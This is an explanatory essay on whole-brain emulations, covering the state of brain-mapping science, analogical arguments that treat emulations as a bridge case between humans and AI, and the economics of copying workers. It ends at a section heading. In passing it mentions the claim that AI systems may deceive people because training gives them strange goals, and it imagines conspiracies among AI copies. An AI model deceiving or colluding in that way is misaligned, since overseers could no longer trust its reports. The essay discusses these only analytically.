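# Emulated human minds as a test case between humans and AI

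## What is an emulated human mind, and how near is one?

A whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. The economist Robin Hanson shortens the name to "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016), and older writers call the process of making one "uploading". Emulations interest people who think about artificial intelligence because they would fall between humans and AI systems. An emulation would have a human psychology, since it would work as a human brain does. It would also be software, so anyone with the right hardware could duplicate it, store it or run it faster, as companies do with AI systems today.

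*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs by the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches the outputs in another way a simulation. Its example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

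A good emulation is supposed to preserve the person's skills, memories, temperament and values, and the ability to keep learning. An emulation in this sense can still be poor, and how errors would change the resulting mind is a large, separate question.

### From a brain to a program

Present methods would destroy the brain they copy. After death, technicians would chemically preserve the brain's structure, cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section with an electron microscope. The images would be detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software would align the images and trace each neuron from section to section, and people would correct the tracing errors, which is called proofreading. The result would be a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.

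A wiring diagram alone does not compute anything. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) lists some of what it leaves out: the exact strength of each synapse, the delay across it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to get these from living tissue, by recording neurons while an animal behaves or by switching chosen neurons on and off and watching how the others respond. They also need the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Much of learning consists of these changes, so a model with perfect wiring but no such rules could not form new memories.

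Once the builders had the structure and rules, they would run the model, connect it to a real or virtual body, and compare its behaviour and internal activity with the original's. Where the model differed from the original, they would collect better data.

If emulation worked, Hanson writes, an em would be easy to copy onto blank hardware, and the copy would start with exactly the same memories and habits, then diverge. Ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes (minutes as the em lives them), so an accident need erase no more than the last few minutes of experience. An operator could pause an em for a year and restart it, or send it to another city as a file. A "kilo-em" would run at a thousand times human speed and a "milli-em" at a thousandth, with hardware costs roughly proportional to speed. Training an em as a surgeon for twenty years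 would produce as many surgeons as there was hardware to run them, whereas training a human for that long produces one, who works at one speed in one place and eventually dies.

### What Hanson takes for granted

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to model small parts of the brain before they learned to build human-level AI. He argued that fast, cheap replication would bring back Darwinian evolution of human values, and that wages would fall while total wealth rose. He took the engineering as given. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) examined it in *Whole brain emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. They thought emulation was a formidable challenge but could be reached by extrapolating existing technology, which they did not think was true of AI. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran many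 randomised projections of computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible.

*The Age of Em* returned to the social question at book length. It assumes the technology exists and applies standard physics, economics and social science to work out what follows, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that ems are cheap to make and copy, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. It also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. Finally, it assumes that ems are opaque, because brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks. For example, nobody can transfer fluent French from one em to another. By the same reasoning, nobody can merge two copies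 that have spent a year apart, since each has changed in ways that no engineer can understand.

People could know enough to run a brain but too little to improve it. Emulators for old computers offer a precedent. Someone who writes one for a Commodore 64 has to reproduce the machine's instructions and timing, and the old programs will then run unmodified, whether or not the programmer understands them. Hanson's opacity assumption is important because it keeps his ems human. If engineers could freely rewrite them, ems would soon become another kind of designed AI. His assumption that other AI would progress slowly has held up worst, but the ems' humanity doesn't depend on it.

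### Where the science stands

The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, was the first animal to have its connectome mapped, at an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Several complete maps of the adult fruit fly brain now exist, and zebrafish maps are being proofread. Models of the worm in a virtual body reproduce particular behaviours.

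Recording neural activity has advanced more slowly than mapping the brain's wiring. No method yet captures every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even the worm's. Researchers therefore have improving wiring diagrams but no full record of activity to test a model against. They also do not know which biological details matter. Hormones, glial cells and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond might each be essential, but most models omit them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

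No one has yet produced a mouse connectome. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of that report, explains why in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging one would cost $200–300 million, that human proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. He attributes the drop to a method of swelling tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes suffice, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that does much of the proofreading. His forecast works out at under $1.50 a neuron, about a seventieth of what the zebrafish projects pay, and relies on methods that no one has yet run at this scale.

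The closest thing to a full-size model of the human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It had all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. But the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that computers are approaching the necessary size, but it shows very little about anyone's mind.

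If emulation first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the end of the century. Even then, the emulation might not reproduce a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly set aside the question of preserving a personality, but preserving one is essential for Hanson's purposes.

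### The fly of March 2026

News from this spring may make emulation seem nearer than this section suggests. In early March, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", in a post quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

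The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined parts that other groups and its own engineer Philip Shiu had already published. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons, and activity spreads through the wiring. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has over a thousand) and uses them to set speed, turning, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate a walking fly, move the legs. The team set the links between brain and body by hand. The visual system had so little influence on behaviour that Eon Systems describes its activity as somewhat "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

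The controllers produce most of the walking, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation. A body already programmed to balance and step will turn even a garbled signal into a plausible stride. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made much the same point with an experiment. Her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, adds that a random network might have done as well. Shiu conceded in the same article that the demonstration is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

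Brunton's result does not count against the brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, because that model had no training of this kind. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses in the map times one constant for the whole brain. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity still reached the neurons that drive feeding, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. This is impressive for such a crude model, and it is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of what a fly does.

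Work on fly brains is weaker evidence about people. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike and their wiring drives their function, while much of the mammalian cortex's function depends on learning. An emulation of a particular person would have to capture exactly what that person had learned. Mineault was responding to a newer map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which set off a craze this September for connecting fly brains to video games. Including the nerve cord is an advance because it carries the brain's commands to the muscles. But Mineault's summary was "we have not uploaded flies", and most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement.

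### Why most forecasters expect AI first

Hanson, by contrast, made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox that when machines of human-level intelligence first control more computing power than people do, most of the machines' computing power will belong to systems derived from brain emulations. He reasons that a human mind has accumulated an enormous amount of finely adjusted detail, and that the world economy has adjusted to that detail. Anyone who can copy it should therefore have an advantage over those who have to reinvent it.

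Few people seem to agree with Robin Hanson that ems will come before AI built by other means. He has a bet on this with the researcher Matthew Barnett, and in autumn 2024 the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning, based on 71 forecasts (Barnett's question page, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*). Hanson doesn't need to be very optimistic about brain scanning to hold his position, because he has said that artificial general intelligence probably won't arrive until 2150. *The Age of Em* predicts cheap ems "within perhaps a century". Someone who accepts that date but expects artificial general intelligence sooner has no reason to take his side of the bet.

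His argument from cost also has a gap that was harder to see when he made it. The developers of language models trained general algorithms on what people had written, and captured much of the accumulated detail without copying a brain or designing a mind piece by piece. Brain emulation, meanwhile, still requires fixing, slicing and imaging tissue, which takes time however good the software becomes.

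For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. Participants rated brain simulations as the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. This bias should make the probabilities higher and the dates earlier, but it gives less reason to doubt the participants' comparison of brain simulations with machine-learning systems.

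If AI does come first, emulations may arrive too late to matter economically, or never arrive. They can still help us think about AI, even before anyone has scanned a brain. One claim is that AI will push down wages because a firm can copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware. The same reasoning applies to ems, whose minds are human, so the claim cannot depend on AI having an alien psychology. Another claim, that AI systems will deceive us because training gives them strange goals, does not carry over to a faithful emulation. Nobody can check a statement about ems by looking at one, so each has to rest on what we know about people and on what we have stipulated about the machine.

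## How can an imagined case isolate a difference between humans and AI?

Most predictions about ems and future AI systems are arguments by analogy that start from something we know about people. In the standard form of such an argument, one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid. In 1785, he thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons.

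The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Rows where the columns match make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy, terms John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. Features within each column can also be related to each other, as having a moon might be to supporting life.

Many matches and differences are irrelevant to an analogy, so counting them is a poor way to judge it. Hesse therefore required that, in the source, the shared features be causally connected to the feature someone wants to infer. She also required that the differences include no essential feature of the source. But "essential" has no fixed meaning. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and someone who knows this may correctly guess that a cube has the largest volume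 of any box with a given surface area, even though the difference between flat and solid figures is about as essential as any between figures.

Paul Bartha's 2010 approach begins with the reason the feature and the conclusion go together in the source. For the rectangle, that reason is a proof. The analogy is promising if what the proof relies on could have counterparts for boxes. A difference is a "critical disanalogy", and defeats the argument, only if it removes something the reason depends on.

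An experienced bookkeeper earns far more than it costs to keep her alive, because training a bookkeeper takes years and each one can do only one person's work. Cheap copying of her mind would remove both obstacles, so copyability is a critical difference in any argument that infers an AI system's pay from hers. She also stops trusting a business partner who keeps lying to her, because she remembers what he did and learns from it. Copying wouldn't change that, since every copy would remember the lies. An AI system that kept no memory between conversations would be different, but the cause would be how its mind works rather than its ability to be copied.

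It is not obvious why large conspiracies among people tend to leak. Perhaps humans are bad at keeping secrets, or perhaps the conspirators are different people with different interests. Only the first explanation would apply to a conspiracy among fresh copies of one emulated person, or em. Ems can therefore serve as a bridge case between humans and AI. Imagining such a conspiracy forces anyone who argues from human conspiracies to AI to decide which explanation they believe, though it produces no new data.

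### Changing one thing at a time

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill used the name "method of difference" for isolating a difference by experiment. If two cases share every circumstance except one, and an effect occurs only in the case with that circumstance, then the circumstance is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. In Mill's example, an experimenter takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas, and the bird suffocates before anything else has had time to change. Mill allowed the two cases to differ in ways already known to be irrelevant. Even so, he thought that suitable pairs very seldom occur in nature and that people usually have to make them by experiment.

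Humans and AI systems make a very poor pair by this standard, because they differ in almost everything. Ems allow comparisons that change fewer things at once. The table below, constructed for this reference, sorts six cases by psychology, copyability and serial speed. Copyability is whether someone can duplicate the working mind for little more than the cost of hardware to run it. Serial speed is how much thinking one mind does per unit of calendar time, with a human at 1. The figure of 100 in the table is arbitrary.

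| Case | Psychology | Copyable? | Serial speed | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | No | 1 | Starting point |
| Em copied at human speed | Human | Yes | 1 | Against the human: copying |
| Fast em that nobody may copy | Human | No | 100 | Against the human: speed |
| Standard em | Human | Yes | 100 | Against the human: copying and speed together |
| Robot-like em | Human, but unusually docile and hard-working | Yes | 100 | Against the standard em: docility and devotion to work |
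| AI system | Not human | Yes | 100 | Against the standard em: everything else about the mind |

The idea of the robot-like em comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who expects employers to copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson quotes him in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, where he also reports Caplan's test of five pages of Hanson's predictions.

A real AI system might run faster or slower than an em, and comparing the two would then mix up the effects of speed with those of psychology. Both therefore run at 100 times human speed here. Extrapolating from one speed to another is also risky. Mill notes that a certain amount of heat may make a body expand, while twice as much melts it and three times as much decomposes it. Life at a million times human speed might likewise differ in kind from life at 100 times.

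### Splitting the gap in two

Let Y stand for whatever outcome is of interest, such as a wage or the chance of a strike, and write it as Y(psychology, copyability, speed). An ordinary human is then Y(human, no, 1), the standard em is Y(human, yes, 100) and the AI system is Y(AI, yes, 100). The gap between human and AI splits into two steps:

Y(AI, yes, 100) − Y(human, no, 1)
= [Y(human, yes, 100) − Y(human, no, 1)]
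+ [Y(AI, yes, 100) − Y(human, yes, 100)]

The first bracket is the step from human to em, and the second is the step from em to AI. The equation is always true because the em's outcome is added once and subtracted once.

Economists do something similar with pay gaps. *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) starts from the standard method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into a part due to observable factors and an unexplained part. To study the pay gap between men and women, an economist might estimate what women would earn if employers rewarded their education and experience as they reward men's. Nobody observes that wage, but it provides a middle point between the two real averages. The em is the same kind of middle point, but a much less reliable one, because the economist can at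 least estimate the imaginary wage from real wages.

Let Y be the price a firm pays for as much bookkeeping as one person does in an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this price is $30 for a human, $4 for a standard em and $3 for an AI system. Of the $27 gap between human and AI, $26 lies between human and em, and $1 between em and AI. If these were real prices, AI's freedom from boredom, which ems lack, could explain only $1 of the gap.

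Attributing that dollar to "AI psychology" would still leave its cause unclear, because the term covers everything that distinguishes an AI system's mind from a human one, including its training, goals and memory. The second step includes everything that remains after accounting for copying and speed, so it can show that something about the mind matters without showing what. The robot-like em helps a little. If it also charged $3, its docility and hard work would be enough to explain the last dollar without the AI's stranger features.

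The first step can also be divided. Suppose copying comes first and lowers the price to $4. Speeding up the copies then saves nothing if hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes. Now suppose speed comes first, so that each em can do the work of a hundred people but nobody may copy it, and the price falls to, say, $12. Copying then lowers it to $4. The price falls by $26 in total either way, but copying accounts for all of the fall in the first order and less than a third in the second, because copying and speed are partly substitutes. Either can supply the extra bookkeeping.

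### When copying matters only to humans

The same thing can happen between the two main steps. Ignoring speed, let Y now be the hours a month that a worker loses to disputes over who owns her home. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, an ordinary person loses two hours. After copying, two people remember buying the house and both want to live in it, so each loses twelve. An AI system with no attachment to a home loses none, whether or not it has been copied.

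| | Not copyable | Copyable |
|---|---|---|
| Human psychology | 2 | 12 |
| AI psychology | 0 | 0 |

The figure for the copyable AI is two hours lower than the figure for the human. If we start with the human and add copying first, which gives the em, the figure rises by ten hours, and changing the psychology then lowers it by twelve. If we change the psychology first, which gives an AI system that nobody can copy, the figure falls by two hours, and adding copying then has no effect. Both calculations are correct. Copying has an effect only when the psychology is human, so no single number measures how much of the gap is due to copying.

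Mill distinguished two ways that causes combine. In the first, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. When two forces push a body north and east, for example, it ends up where it would have been had each acted in turn. The second is like hydrogen and oxygen forming water, whose properties can't be found by adding up those of the two gases. Mill considered the first pattern the general rule, even in social and political matters, and the second an exception. It's hard to be as confident that effects add up for ems, because the way copying affects people often depends on what they care about.

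One remedy is to report the combined effect separately. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2012) proposes a formula for this that does not depend on the order of the steps. It separates the effect of each change alone from the effect the changes have only in combination, which economists call an interaction effect. With the human as the baseline, copying alone adds ten hours, AI psychology alone removes two, and the interaction removes another ten, so the total is again minus two.

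Another remedy is to average each factor's effect over the possible orders. On average, copying then adds five hours and psychology subtracts seven. But the five-hour figure is accurate for neither humans nor AI systems, because copying adds ten hours to a human's disputes and none to an AI system's.

Moral philosophers run into the same difficulty when they try to show that a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor, because the factor can make a great difference in one pair of cases and none in another. Brown (2020) observes in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that such "contrast arguments" presuppose that values add up. Shelly Kagan (1988) named this mistake in *The additive fallacy*.

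The choice of order therefore depends on the question. Going through the em tests whether people would have AI's economic effects if firms could copy them. To find out whether a ban on copying AI systems would change those effects, one needs the other order, which goes through an uncopied AI. The table of six leaves out that case, but it is easier to study than the em because a company can already run a single instance of an AI system and slow it down.

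### What has to stay fixed

The first step isolates copying and speed only if the psychology stays the same. According to Caplan's review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), Hanson often reasons that because ems are copies of humans, they will typically do what humans typically do in the same situation. But Hanson also says that only a tiny, hand-picked group of people would have copies. What is typical of humans in general may not be typical of that group, even if every emulation is perfect. Comparing an em with the person scanned avoids this problem. If employers would choose unusual people to copy, that choice is a separate step, from the average human to the chosen one.

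Caplan also objects that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me" and builds the whole book on that assumption. Hanson answers this objection in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*. The assumption needs defending in a forecast, but it is a stipulation when ems are used to compare humans with AI, because without it the em would be no use as a bridge case.

Other changes can accompany copying in an imagined case. Caplan (2016) expects that most people would not see ems as human, that legal systems would follow them, and that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. If he is right and ems receive only their running costs, we could learn nothing about copying from their low pay, because an owner can impose that on a slave whether or not the slave can be copied. To learn about copying, we have to imagine an em who is free to quit. Mill noticed this general problem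 in his laboratory examples, where the effect may come from the means of making a change rather than the change itself. In the case of ems, someone has to pay for scanning a brain and may want to own the resulting em.

Copying also makes another change, editing, less risky, because an operator can alter one copy and keep the original in case the alteration goes wrong. Saving is a separate change from copying, though the two are easily confused. Backups could make an em less afraid of accidents even if only one of her was ever at work. Copying alone would also not make labour cheap. If the hardware for each copy cost a billion dollars, a firm would still hire human bookkeepers.

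Behaviour can change even when psychology is held fixed, because a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. For example, a surgeon might never have taken a serious physical risk because her children depend on her. After copying, one of her copies might volunteer for a dangerous rescue while another stays at home with the children. This new behaviour could come from the same concern for her children. Ems would also go on learning. The standard em in the table lives through a century of subjective time in one calendar year, and by the end of it she might have little in common with the woman who was scanned. That change counts as an effect of speed, and would count as a change of psychology only if someone had edited her or started with a different person.

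The method also needs reliable predictions about ems, but all the evidence about people comes from humans who could not be copied and who lived at ordinary human speed. Some predictions, such as how much a firm would save on training, need little psychology, but predicting whether a woman would trust her copy, or grieve for it, needs much more. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract lightning as well, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can yet test a prediction about ems by experiment.

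### Do far-fetched cases leave out too much?

In *Real people*, Kathleen Wilkes (1988) attacked philosophers' habit of testing ideas about personal identity on invented cases. In her view, a thought experiment, like a real one, has to isolate the factor under study and specify the background conditions. One of her targets was the story in which people split in two, as amoebas do. She asked how often this happens, whether anyone can predict or prevent it, whether marriage still exists, and what happens to universities if they double in size every few days. She concluded that the whole background was "incomprehensible".

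Her questions are easy to adapt to ems. We can ask who pays for the hardware, whether an em can refuse to be copied, and whether the courts treat two copies as one person. A prediction about wages or trust might depend on any of the answers.

Simon Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, replied that Wilkes was confusing us with the people in the story, and defended his reply two years later in *Reconsidering a transplant* (2016). A philosopher who asks whether someone would survive a brain transplant wants to know how we apply our present concept of a person, so she doesn't have to predict what concept people would have if transplants were common. His reply works well for questions about concepts, but it doesn't help with ems, where the question is what they would do. Beck concedes in a footnote that we do not know how people would behave if circumstances changed radically. He adds that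 a storyteller can stipulate it, but stipulating how ems would behave assumes the answer to the question.

Beck also replies, more usefully, that the complications that worry Wilkes are often optional, because a case meant to isolate one condition can leave everything else as it is. The splitting need not be spontaneous or frequent, or affect any institution. An argument about ems can be limited in the same way. It could concern one firm that makes ten copies of one willing bookkeeper, under present employment law and at a stated price for hardware. These details answer most of Wilkes's questions, but the conclusion then applies only to that firm, and not to an economy with billions of ems, where the law and the price of everything might be different.

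Beck also argues that thought experiments are much better at refuting theories than at confirming them. A story that fits one theory can also fit competing theories, but a single counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary. Suppose someone claims that only a mind without human needs and feelings could undercut human workers on price. The ten bookkeepers are a counterexample if they could do the work for less while remaining as human as the original. Showing this takes much less detail than forecasting the average wage in a world of ems. Beck adds that a description with little detail must not hide a deep impossibility.

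Alfonso Muñoz-Corcuera also rejects Wilkes's criticisms in *Thought experiments in personal identity* (2017), because he thinks we should understand thought experiments as mental models. But people build these models from experience of ordinary human life, so the models will be least reliable for situations that have no parallel in it. We can estimate fairly well what a firm would save by copying a bookkeeper, but perhaps nobody knows how the copies would share her marriage. The second question is much closer to what worried Wilkes.

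## What does cheap copying do to wages and growth?

A firm's savings from copying a worker would depend mostly on costs, so wages are a good first test of the comparison. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that if people can copy skilled workers cheaply, pay will fall until it barely covers the cost of running a copy. He has also argued that the economy would then grow far faster than it ever has, but the wage argument is simpler and stronger.

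### Copying a contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, paintings and job, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If legal work paid well above that minimum, the copy would not need savings, because a lender could advance the price of her hardware and she could repay the loan from her wages.

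Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 human lawyers do all the contract work in a market at $200 an hour, and running an em costs $20 an hour. Suppose also that clients spend a fixed total on contracts, so they buy twice as many hours when the price halves.

| Lawyers at work | Pay per hour | Surplus over an em's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 | $180 |
| 2,000 | $100 | $80 |
| 4,000 | $50 | $30 |
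| 8,000 | $25 | $5 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $0 |

As long as there is a surplus, making another copy can profit the copy herself, her lender or an owner. Copying stops when there are 10,000 lawyers, each earning $20 an hour. By then the human lawyers who can't live on that wage have left, even though the trade employs ten times as many lawyers as before. Clients still spend $200,000 an hour in total, but nearly all of it now pays for running ems.

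The argument assumes that ems, or their owners, compete for work instead of agreeing to keep prices up, and that nobody limits the number of copies. It also assumes that an em's work is a close substitute for a human's, and that at least one capable lawyer has copies who will work for that pay.

The premise about willingness asks for less than it seems to. Most lawyers might find the idea of copying themselves repellent, but then they would simply not make copies, and copies of the one who didn't mind would take the work. If she insisted on $25 an hour so that her copies could afford a nicer virtual home, pay would stop at $25, unless an equally good lawyer would accept $21. (What this selection would do to people's values is a separate question.)

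The assumption that ems could replace human workers is less secure. Hanson concedes that early ems would lack ordinary bodies, that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and that a thousand copies of one person may think too much alike for creative work. He thinks sameness could even be an advantage in contract law, since clients would know exactly what they were getting. Where no em has the right training, copies would borrow money to learn the trade if it paid enough to cover the loan.

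Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula for the wage. It adds together the cost of hardware, each copy's share of the training bill, and an extra payoff large enough to bring a second productive em into competition with the first. Dividing the training cost greatly reduces its effect on the wage. If training a lawyer costs $400,000, it adds $5 to every hour of an 80,000-hour human career. If 8,000 copies share that training and each works 2,000 hours before it goes out of date a year later, it adds 2.5 cents an hour. The extra payoff is harder to estimate. Anyone thinking of training a second lawyer knows that her arrival will drive down the high fees that made the trade attractive, so they need to expect some profit even after fees fall.

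So wages need not fall all the way to the cost of hardware and utilities. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of that cost once technicians have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the example, wages could then be as high as about $80 an hour.

Differences in pay would shrink too. In a passage from his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that most of the extra pay for being clever, healthy or good-looking would disappear, because the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any others. Firms that now hire few lawyers and many janitors because lawyers cost more would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

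### What one emulation would cost now

A rough estimate from 2026 is that running one human emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI data centres. Most of the chips are needed for their memory, which must hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

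At these prices nobody would copy the lawyer to save money. The cost would first have to fall 200-fold, or nearly eight halvings, which would take about 15 years at one halving every two years. The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two either way. By the same estimate, the chips might run an emulation at up to five times human speed. At five times, an hour of work would cost $8,000, and a little over five halvings would be enough. The estimate also assumes that somebody has already solved the scientific problems of emulation.

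Once copying became profitable, wages would fall over several years rather than all at once. When an em costs $199 an hour to run, competition from copies can lower a $200 wage by only a dollar. After that, wages would fall with the price of hardware. If that price halved every two years, the fall from $200 to the $20 in the table would take between six and seven years. Reaching $20 would require a 2,000-fold fall from today's cost, or about eleven halvings. By then, AI systems could probably do much of the same work for less.

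### What could keep wages up

A legal limit on copying would keep pay up if everyone obeyed it. In the example, a limit of 2,000 lawyers holds pay at $100, and permit holders keep the $80 surplus on each em. But an em can draft contracts from anywhere, so a country that ignored the limit could undercut everyone else. Hanson therefore thinks limiting copies would take strong global coordination and strong surveillance, which he expects to be hard to manage.

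A country may be able to protect some workers without help from other countries. For example, it could let only licensed humans practise law. Its businesses would then pay $200 for legal work that their foreign competitors bought for $20. Licensing would do much less for people who make goods for export, because customers abroad could buy from a country that uses ems.

Someone who owned the only scan of a good contract lawyer would also have a reason to keep the price high. Making 10,000 copies would bring pay down to $20 an hour and leave the owner with no profit. Making 1,000 and charging just under $200 an hour for each would replace every human lawyer and earn the owner a profit of nearly $180,000 an hour. Hanson expects sellers of em labour, like sellers of software, to charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover what they spent on training. The ems might still receive only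 their running costs, so clients could pay more than the ems earn, and a human lawyer's pay depends on what clients pay. The owner's advantage would last until someone trained a rival or stole a copy.

The members of a clan (all the copies of one scanned person) could try the same thing for themselves. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member was free to make more. Whether they would keep to this depends on how loyal people are to their copies. But loyalty within one clan isn't enough, because copies of another good lawyer would gain by undercutting it. The clans would have to make and enforce an agreement with one another, and Hanson's wage result assumes that they don't.

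Hanson argues that slave-owning would lose most of its profit once competition had brought the price of an em's work down to the cost of running her. An owner who pays an em nothing still has to pay for her hardware, and a free em would be working for almost nothing above that cost anyway.

### From 4% growth to 45%

Copying could also change how fast an economy grows. People can now build factories much faster than they can raise and train the workers to run them. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what would happen if factories could produce substitutes for the workers as well. His simplest model has one equation for output:

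Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads (Hanson also includes education), and M is ordinary computers. An input's exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, which for labour is about 0.25%. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them, which includes ems and would include AI systems with the same abilities.

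Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While only humans can do human work, the economy's steady growth rate is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

When machines can replace people, the weight of 0.25 on labour moves from the human population to computers, and growth becomes

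(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator of the fraction is five times as large because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator is about half as large because the economy can turn output into more workers, who produce more output.

As in the lawyer's trade, investors keep building machine workers until the wage falls to the cost of having one, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. If machines can live on less than humans can, wages may fall below what a human needs to survive. Hanson gets this result whether the machines have owners or are independent and repay the loans that created them, because in both cases the people who paid for a machine have to get their money back from its work.

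The conclusion about wages depends on the assumption that machines can do everything. If even a small amount of work is reserved for humans, that conclusion reverses, while growth hardly slows. Suppose customers want only humans to do some work, perhaps for reasons of status, and this work has a weight of 0.05 out of labour's 0.25. Output then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it. Wages start from a lower base, because humans share a twentieth of output instead of a quarter, but at 31% growth a year they would make up the difference in less than six years and then keep rising.

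Hanson also models an economy with many types of job, in which computers start with the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage. Each job that machines do well makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so human wages can rise a great deal for a long time before they eventually fall. Rising wages alongside automation until now are therefore weak evidence against his view. This gradual automation describes AI better than it describes ems. A good em could do any desk work the original person could do from her first day, so the simple model, with its sudden switch, fits ems better.

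Hanson calls his estimates conservative, and several of his choices are. When he raises the exponents by 20%, for example, the doubling time falls below six months. But he also generously assumes that people can build any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out.

### Could output double every month?

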